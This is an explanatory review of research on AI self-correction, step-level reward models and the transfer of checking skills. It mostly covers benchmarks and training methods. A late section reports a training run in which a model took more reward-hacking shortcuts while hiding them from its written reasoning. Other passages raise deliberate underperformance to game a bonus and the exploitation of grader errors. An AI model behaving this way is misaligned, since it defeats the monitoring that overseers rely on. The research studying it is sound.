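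Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on stored corrections. They collected many two-attempt records from the original model and used them to train two versions of it. One version learned only from records in which a wrong answer became right. The other learned from artificial pairs, each matching a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The table compares both versions with the original model and with SCoRe, the method the team developed afterwards. All figures are percentages of the same competition mathematics problems.

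| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

One reason for the poor results was distribution shift. The stored mistakes came from the model before fine-tuning. As training on the artificial pairs continued, the model got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the ones it now made. DAgger addresses the same problem by training a learner on the situations its own actions lead to.

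The other reason was that the fine-tuned models often repeated their first answer with little or no change, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. Adding examples in which both attempts were right made this worse for the model trained on artificial pairs. That model then never turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse.

Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the distribution shift, but it didn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second attempts, both attempts improved, but the gain from the first to the second did not. A model can earn this reward by fixing its mistakes or by solving the problem the first time and repeating the answer, so success on the training problems doesn't show which it has learned to do.

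### How SCoRe works

SCoRe makes repeating the first answer less rewarding. It has two stages:

1. The training rewards only a correct second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. Since the first attempts can't improve much, the model has to earn its reward by changing wrong answers.
2. The training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them:

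bonus = α × (second score − first score)

A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is a positive number chosen by the developers. If α is 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a bonus of 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 2. Repeating an answer earns no bonus. In principle, a model could collect the bonus by getting its first attempt wrong on purpose and then correcting it. But the accuracy of first attempts rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so this doesn't seem to have happened.

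Both stages of SCoRe contributed to the improvement between attempts. With the full method, the second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the first. This gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Replacing reinforcement learning in the second stage with fine-tuning on successful revisions also reduced the gain to 2.2 points and lowered the final accuracy to 58.4%.

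SCoRe training mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. Before training, review lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points; afterwards, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix, though, and it fixed 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% before training.

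In programming, training on artificial pairs helped a model repair programs written by another model, but the skill didn't carry over to its own. On the other model's programs, the training raised the success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as the 60.6% reached with SCoRe. On a different test, where the models reviewed their own programs, the success rate of the model trained on pairs fell from 56.1% to 54.3% after review, while the SCoRe model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

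### Self-checking in reasoning models

Reasoning models have since made self-checking common. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or on text written by models trained that way. When working through a problem, these models often stop, flag a step as possibly wrong and try something else.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Tyen and colleagues' test of finding mistakes to newer models. The table shows the percentage of solutions for which each model gave the right location or correctly reported no mistake.

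| | Closing brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking swapped objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17 | 41 | 44 | 62 | 35 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 15 | 57 | 76 | 83 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 38 | 77 | 76 | 84 | 51 |
| o3 | 89 | 83 | 91 | 92 | 64 |

OpenAI's o3 did far better than GPT-4, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of reasoning training. The GPT-4 scores match those from Tyen and colleagues' simplest method, in which the model named the faulty step without writing out its reasoning. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step separately, it scored 91% on tracking objects but only 10% on logical deduction. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 is fairer, and the reasoning version did clearly better on three of the five tasks.

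PaLM 2 wrote those solutions, so the test measures how well models find another model's mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing self-correction. In its experiment, a model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserts an error, and the first model continues. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 96% of school mathematics problems normally and 89% after such an error. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, also solved 96% normally but only 43% after an error.

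von Recum and colleagues disturbed the working of nine reasoning models in seven ways, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most of the models recovered nearly every time, partly because the researchers used only problems that all nine could already solve. Another model also wrote the errors. The results therefore don't show how often reasoning models catch their own mistakes on problems they find hard.

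Accuracy fell most consistently when another model rewrote the working so far, adding no errors and keeping the content but removing much of the hesitation. Sentences expressing doubt then made up about 8% of what the models wrote, compared with about 15% normally. Some models also wrote much less when the rewriting came early. The models seem to have continued in the confident style of the rewritten text and checked less. A collection of polished papers and judgments could encourage the same style.

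Prompting the models to doubt themselves wasn't always enough. Adding "Wait" after the start of an unrelated piece of reasoning helped by about 20 percentage points when the interruption came early. Adding it after a wrong step helped by less than one point, although there was little room for improvement.

### Did reinforcement learning create the habit?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and R1-Zero began to check and revise its own working. Rewarding right answers may be enough to create self-checking, or pretraining may have already supplied the habit and the rewards made it more common.

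Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested the second explanation using Countdown, the number game from the earlier experiments on search. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two pretrained models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Both began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failed attempts more often than Llama did.

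They then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when all the examples showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers. To test whether extra length alone helped, the researchers used examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens, and Llama stayed at about 30–35%.

In another experiment, Llama improved at a similar rate to Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web text selected to contain more of these behaviours. Text that shows people checking and backtracking can therefore prepare a model to benefit from rewards, but most published papers and judgments omit these steps.

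This is good evidence that the starting habits matter, at least in a game where the model can easily detect that an attempt has missed the target. The explanation also makes sense in general, because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually does. Silver and colleagues favour it too, since ordinary models recovered from some of the inserted errors, but their evidence is weaker because those models had already been trained further after pretraining.

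Training that strengthens a habit can also change how a model uses it. Early in the training, Qwen wrote out its checks, noting for example that a result was too high. Later it tried one combination after another without comment. SCoRe started with a model that sometimes fixed its wrong answers but far more often changed correct answers to wrong ones, and reinforcement learning made its reviews useful. A model may learn the behaviour in pretraining and learn much of when to use it from the rewards.

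### Where unaided review now helps

More recent results are better than those of 2023, but they vary by task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed their own answers to several kinds of problem. Answers to SAT puzzles were the easiest to check. In these puzzles, the solver is given a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and must find values that satisfy them all. Finding the values can be hard, but checking a proposed answer only requires going through the list.

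The table shows the percentage of answers that changed from wrong to right, then the percentage that changed from right to wrong. The reasoning questions are the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a varied question set. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning.

| | SAT puzzles | Reasoning questions | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
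| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On the SAT puzzles, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On the other questions they made many changes of both kinds, and the net gain was often small. Gemini Pro (version 3 in the first two columns and 2.5 in the last) gained least, partly because it had fewer mistakes to fix in the first two columns. It may also have corrected itself before giving its first answer.

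Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it was to check the answers to each type of BBEH question. Review tended to help more on the types rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. On types rated low for both ease of checking and the amount of reasoning involved, such as recommending a film, review had almost no effect or made the answers worse. This pattern suggests that review should help a model more when it has added up a table wrongly than when it has misjudged whether a sample is large enough.

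Asking a model to reconsider can also make its answers worse on tasks with no single right answer. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess certain words. When asked to reconsider its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The model seems to have treated the request as an instruction to change the clue.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with a majority vote among several new answers, which had beaten debate between models in Huang and colleagues' test. So even the gains from review don't show that it is the best use of the extra computation.

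Weak starting scores can still make review look better than it is. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods across a range of models. One method of unaided review raised average accuracy on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. If the researchers kept that format, the first attempts probably had a problem, such as unclear instructions or answers in the wrong form. Tie and colleagues also found that additional review gave reasoning models little benefit and took much more time.

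Small models can have trouble fixing their errors even when they receive the correct answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own failed solutions together with the right answers. The models had to write themselves a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then try the question again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but some of the gain may have come from having another try. Many hints were too general or contained faulty logic, and longer hints tended to help less. The reasoning models gained no more than the others.

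## Does grading each step of reasoning teach checking?

Training that scores only final answers rewards flawed reasoning as much as sound reasoning when both reach the right answer. Scoring each step is one remedy, and it seems close to what a careful reviewer does. Most of the research uses mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is right.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a hospital has 200 nurses. In spring 38 leave, in autumn 27 leave, and the question is how many remain. A model writes:

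1. 38 + 27 = 55 nurses left.
2. 200 − 55 = 135 nurses remain.

Suppose a solution drops a carried ten in its first step and subtracts ten too few in its second, so the errors cancel and the final answer is right. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, so this solution gets full marks and training makes both mistakes more likely. Process supervision scores each step, so the solution loses marks at the first step. PCAOB inspectors similarly treat an audit without enough evidence as deficient, even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

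If the model had subtracted correctly and written 200 − 55 = 145, the step would be correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and people could reasonably disagree about how to mark it. Many researchers avoid this problem by asking only for the first mistake.

### How a step grader works

A *process reward model*, or step grader, is a language model that developers train to score the steps of a solution. They label the steps in a collection of solutions as correct or incorrect. The grader reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then predicts that step's label. If it gives "incorrect" a probability of 90% after the wrong step "38 + 27 = 55", the loss is about 0.1; at 10%, the loss is about 2.3. An *outcome reward model* learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right.

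Developers can use either kind of grader to choose among solutions. A model writes many solutions to the same problem, the grader scores them all, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A step grader's score for a whole solution is usually the product of its step scores:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability the grader gives to that step being correct. With invented probabilities, three solutions to the nurse problem might score as follows:

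| Step 1 | Step 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 38 + 27 = 65 (0.95) | 200 − 65 = 135 (0.95) | 0.90 |
| 38 + 27 = 55 (0.10) | 200 − 55 = 145 (0.60) | 0.06 |
| 38 + 27 = 55 (0.10) | 200 − 55 = 135 (0.20) | 0.02 |

The lucky solution ranks last, below one with a wrong answer. Multiplying the step probabilities also lowers the scores of long solutions. Twenty steps at 98% each give a score of 0.67, while five give 0.90.

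Labels are the main expense in grading each step. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), the earliest projects paid experts to label every step. Later ones had a model finish the solution many times from each step and labeled the step by how often the model reached the right answer. This is cheaper, but the label depends on the model. Suppose the problem is 200 − (38 + 27), which equals 135, and a step says "38 + 27 = 55". A model that subtracts correctly will always get 145 from there, so the step gets a bad label. A model that often subtracts ten too many will sometimes get 135, so the same step gets a better label.

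### The first comparison

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They counted wrong final answers and had people check solutions with right answers for wrong steps. The table shows both error rates as percentages. In every row, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a grader chose one.

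| How the model learned | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome grader | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Step grader | 14.1 | 3.5 |

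Rewarding right answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitating worked solutions, but more of those answers were reached through faulty steps. The figures for faulty steps are rough, since the 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both readers of a solution had to find an error and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

One faulty solution was about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model multiplied correctly to find that he uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote that there are "2 days in a day". The training had not encouraged it to make sense of the words around its calculations.

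The outcome grader was surprisingly good at judging steps, matching people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time but the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the final answer internally. If so, a grader can learn to check steps that nobody has labelled. They warn that the result may depend on the subject, because a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to a right answer.

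### 800,000 labelled steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment at OpenAI. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4 as a step grader on about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current version of the grader had rated highly, since these showed where it was failing.

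They tested the step grader on 500 other problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. Its top-ranked solution was right for 78.2% of the problems, clearly better than with an outcome grader, which did only slightly better than a majority vote. Scoring each solution by its worst step instead of the product of its step scores gave almost the same result, 77.6%.

The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They trained step graders and outcome graders on identical solutions, with the large step grader supplying the labels in place of people. Step labels still worked better than outcome labels. Outcome labels worked better when they came from the large grader than when a program checked only the final answer, presumably because the large grader rejected solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning,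 like the one about the nurses.

The last test used exam questions published after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method chose a correct answer from 100 solutions. AP exams are university-level exams taken in American high schools, and the AMC is a mathematics competition.

| | Questions | Outcome grader | Step grader | Majority vote |
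|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The step grader did best in every subject, although its labels came only from mathematics. The outcome grader did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams. (The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the column adds up to 234.)

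The large grader caught a simple calculation error and a formula that didn't apply, but missed a counting error in a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then returns a random ball. The solution counted five ways for them to exchange balls of the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the grader misses each kind of error.

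### Finding the first wrong step

Choosing a good solution is only indirect evidence of checking, because a grader could do it without knowing where the bad solutions went wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested checking more directly by asking graders to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. It used 3,400 solutions by open models to problems from four sets, ranging from school mathematics to olympiads.

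Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the answers, and even they found it hard. They hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers had to drop about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few experts agreed.

The experts also found that 3.5% of the right answers in the easiest set, GSM8K, were reached through wrong steps, compared with 51.8% in the hardest, Omni-MATH. Uesato and colleagues had used GSM8K, so their observation that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers seems to hold for easy problems but not for hard ones. The cheap method of labelling steps depends on that observation.

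The score in this test is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the grader finds the first mistake and *b* is the share of sound solutions it clears. This differs from the F1 in the clinical tests, which a model could raise by flagging everything. Here a grader that always reports a mistake scores zero, as does one that never does. With *a* at 30% and *b* at 90%, the score is 45%.

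| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, step grader with automatic labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on Lightman's labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without that training | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The second and third rows show the same model with and without the training, a comparison missing from the research on peer review. Learning from human step labels roughly tripled the model's average score, from 19.9 to 56.5. The model also improved on olympiad problems, which are harder than those in the labelled data. The scores may somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because the untrained model had to follow written instructions and reply with a step number, and it may have been bad at that.

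General models given only instructions were often better still. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, far outscored every step grader. Unlike those graders, it could work through the solution before judging it.

### Harder proofs

By 2025, the best step grader had reached 78.3 on ProcessBench. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) then tested graders on 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems asked for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a grader couldn't rely on knowing the final answer. People spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps, and they counted a step as wrong if it relied on an unsupported claim.

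| | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, step grader | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, step grader | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general model | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general model | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The weaker graders failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. Llama's detailed scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound solutions but found the first mistake in only about 1% of the faulty ones. The best general models scored well above the step graders, with GPT-5 at 69.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.5.

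Checking a proof may no longer require the largest models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models came within about 10% of frontier models in accuracy but were less consistent when they checked the same proof again. Combining several specialised prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro without further training. Similarly, when Claude Code checked scientific papers, better instructions led it to use checking abilities it already had.

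Step graders may also get some of their ability from their base models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a grader on its base model's own judgments, without step labels, and describes this as distilling an ability the base model already had. But step labels still help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several ways of training graders and found that one using automatically generated labels did very badly at locating errors. A grader with large-scale step labels scored best on ProcessBench.

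### Science and logic

Lightman and colleagues' exam results are limited evidence that a step grader trained on mathematics will work in the sciences generally, because AP physics and chemistry involve a lot of calculation. The test was also to choose the best of 100 solutions, which is a different task from finding a mistake.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Both step graders and general models found errors much less reliably than in mathematics. Step graders tended to miss errors, while general models tended to report errors that weren't there. A journal that used a step grader would therefore let mistakes through, and one that used a general model would send authors more false alarms.

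The kinds of error may explain part of the drop. Only 8.8% of the errors in this test were miscalculations, and 65.1% were conclusions that didn't follow from the information given. All but two of the step graders had trained only on mathematics. Researchers have begun to test step graders on other kinds of tasks. *GPRM* (2026), for example, includes records of AI agents doing household tasks and shopping online, and the grader has to find the first critical mistake in each record.

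### What the graded model learns

These results are good evidence that a grader can learn to check mathematics. People often hope that a model whose steps are graded will learn to check too, but it may instead learn to write steps that score well.

Lightman and colleagues' experiment can't help decide between these, because they used the grader only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Uesato and colleagues did train the model that wrote the solutions. From the same base model, they trained one version with rewards for right answers and another with rewards for high scores from an outcome grader, which in practice judged the steps. Of the first version's right answers, 12.4% had a wrong step in the reasoning, compared with 5.5% of the second's. For models first trained to imitate human solutions, further training of this kind barely changed that share.

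A model can learn to write fewer wrong steps without learning to check, just as a pupil who practises addition will make fewer mistakes without ever going back over the work. Uesato and colleagues didn't test whether their model had learned to check, which would have required showing it somebody else's faulty solution and asking where the mistake was. SCoRe improved a model's reviews of its own work with rewards for answers alone, so step grading isn't the only way to do that.

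A model can also earn high scores by exploiting a grader's errors. If a grader ranks one wrong solution in a thousand above all the right ones, it will look reliable when choosing among ten solutions, but a set of 1,860 will probably include a wrong solution that it ranks first. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild version of this on their easiest problems, where the outcome grader's choices got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, but the step grader's did not.

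A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in choosing between answers, because training changes the model in whatever direction raises its score. Training with the grader that missed the error about the coloured balls would reward that error, and training with a grader that passes nearly every step would reward almost anything. Pandit and colleagues note that rewarding steps has so far given only limited gains over rewarding answers. They blame this on many step graders judging a step by whether it could still lead to the right answer rather than whether it is correct.

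### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any released model. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem.

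Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of the shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

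In a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The penalty changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts but didn't stop it from taking them, which Google gives as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A step grader for mathematics differs because a wrong sum, such as "38 + 27 = 55", is itself part of the text it grades. But the model could leave the sum out and write only that 135 nurses remain. A grader that scores only the steps on the page would then have no wrong step to mark down. Pandit and colleagues' rule that every claim needs support is one defence, but it works only if the grader can tell when support is missing, and omissions were the errors that models reviewing papers missed most often.

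### Do the written steps show how the model reached its answer?

Grading each step can teach a model to reason well only if the steps it writes are related to how it reaches its answers. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that they might not be, since most of the reasoning could happen in the network's internal activations. In a later example, GPT-4o wrote legal opinions that, under one set of instructions, cited precedents with no measurable effect on its decisions.

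Models also differ in how much they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. A high score makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence of how it works, because the model is better able to write what a grader wants to see, but it doesn't mean that the model hides anything.

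A step grader can't score steps that a model doesn't write down, and newer designs may move some of the reasoning out of the text. OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

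## Does a checking skill learned in one field work in another?

In most experiments where models learned to check for errors, the tasks were mathematics, puzzles or code, so a model that reviews papers or court judgments may have to apply a skill it learned in another field.

The new field can differ from the old one in at least four ways. Suppose a model has learned to check whether the percentages in a table sum to 100, as they should in the table about the nurses.

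| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The content | An engineering report lists the causes of pump failures, and the column sums to 93 |
| The kind of error | The column sums to 100, but the text gives the first figure as 43% and the table gives it as 34% |
| The format | The four percentages appear in a sentence instead of a table |
| The standard | Nurses could tick several reasons, so a total of 104 is correct |

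A model could handle one of these changes and fail at another, but earlier results often combine them. The comparison between astrophysics and machine-learning papers mainly varied the content, since both used the same four kinds of planted error. But GPT-5's trouble with old Supreme Court opinions could come from unfamiliar cases or old-fashioned language, and when step graders trained on mathematics moved to science and logic, both the content and the kinds of error changed.

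### A card game with new values

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed one thing at a time. In their card game, the player combines the values of four cards by arithmetic to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test instructions included the new values. This change created a new standard, because some answers that were correct in training became errors. For example, with a queen, a 7, a 4 and a 3, the player could make 24 under the old rule with 10 + 7 + 4 + 3. Under the new rule that sum is 26, and a correct answer is 12 × 7 ÷ 3 − 4.

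The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model had learned to answer with compass directions such as "north", and the test required "left" or "right" instead, which is mostly a change of format. Two more tests changed only the content. One used pictures of red cards instead of black ones, and the other used streets outside New York.

All the models started from an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that had already received some supervised fine-tuning. For each task, Chu and colleagues trained one copy with more supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of correct results on the changed version of each task.

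| | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Cards, red instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The score probably fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because the model kept giving compass directions when the instructions no longer allowed them, not because it had lost the ability to navigate.

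Reinforcement learning did better in every row, but "generalizes" is a strong word for the first one, where the model still failed 85% of the time. The model could also revise its answer after a program judged each attempt. With one round of this, reinforcement learning improved the card score under the new values by only 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points with ten rounds. The program was finding the errors, and the model seems to have become better at using its corrections under a new rule.

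The title's contrast is also too simple. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning in the card game, every attempt at reinforcement learning failed because the original model gave rambling replies that the program couldn't score. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when too much fine-tuning had already fixed the model on the old one.

### From mathematics to other fields

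Chu and colleagues tested transfer only within each task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models to see whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. Most of the models that had improved in mathematics didn't carry the improvement over to other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually transferred more than fine-tuned ones.

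Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions that had reached the right answer. The other wrote its own solutions and received rewards for right answers. The table shows their scores as percentages.

| | Before | Worked solutions | Rewards |
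|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives the reward-trained model an average of 60.0 across science, programming, planning and medicine, but those four scores average 51.0.)

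The copy trained on rewards improved in every row. The other copy improved a lot in science and planning, but got worse at programming, medical questions and the simpler tasks. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, which would be a serious problem for a model that has to apply a journal's checklist. Some of the gains may come from giving answers in the right form, since the original model's low planning score of 10.7% suggests that it often failed to do so.

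Only one of the twelve tests, HaluEval, comes close to checking somebody else's work. It normally requires a model to judge whether a text contains invented information. The original model scored 35.7%, the copy trained on worked solutions 2.3% and the copy trained on rewards 40.7%. Guessing at a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so if the researchers kept that format, these figures may reflect the form of the replies more than skill at checking. The study is good evidence that practice in mathematics can improve performance in other subjects, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model would find a mistake in a chemistry paper.

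Huan and colleagues also compared each copy's next-word probabilities with the original model's, and found much smaller differences after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the words that this training affected most included "but" and "so". That would fit a model that had learned to stop and reconsider, although such words are only a rough sign of checking.

### Is it the method or the training data?

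In Huan and colleagues' comparison, the copy trained on rewards was the only one that learned from its own attempts. Its advantage may therefore come partly from practising on its own errors, which also helped in the self-correction experiments.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data of models that handle both images and text. It proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples so that fine-tuned models generalise more like those trained with reinforcement learning. It also cites research in which relatively small models reasoned better after learning from a stronger model's solutions than after reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't assume that one method will always transfer better.

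The order of training matters too. According to *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), fine-tuning on a more varied set of worked solutions helps a model generalise better after later reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that a common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from the scores when all the attempts succeed or all fail. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts give a mixture is

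1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance of mixed results is about 99% when *p* is one half, but only 8% when *p* is 1%. Solutions that teach several approaches might increase the number of problems that the model solves only some of the time. The evidence for this explanation is limited to one model and 64 mathematics problems. According to the study, an experiment would have to control the number of mixed results to show that they cause the improvement.

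### Letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on artificial puzzles to be sure which tests were new to the models. The puzzles used two operations on a string of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

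The models were right every time on pairs of operations they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the remaining one, in which the model moves the first letter to the end twice. The models had practised this operation in other pairs, and their working was always correct, but their answer was right only 0.01% of the time.

A model also got correct answers with incorrect working. It had learned to replace the letters of a word and then move the first one to the end, and was then asked to do these steps in the opposite order. It kept using the old order, so its working was wrong every time, but its answers were all correct because both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). Outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, would have given it full marks.

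Models also failed when the format changed. Those trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models that had practised with only one number of operations could not handle a different number. Inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol in the question also lowered their scores, and insertions lowered them the most.

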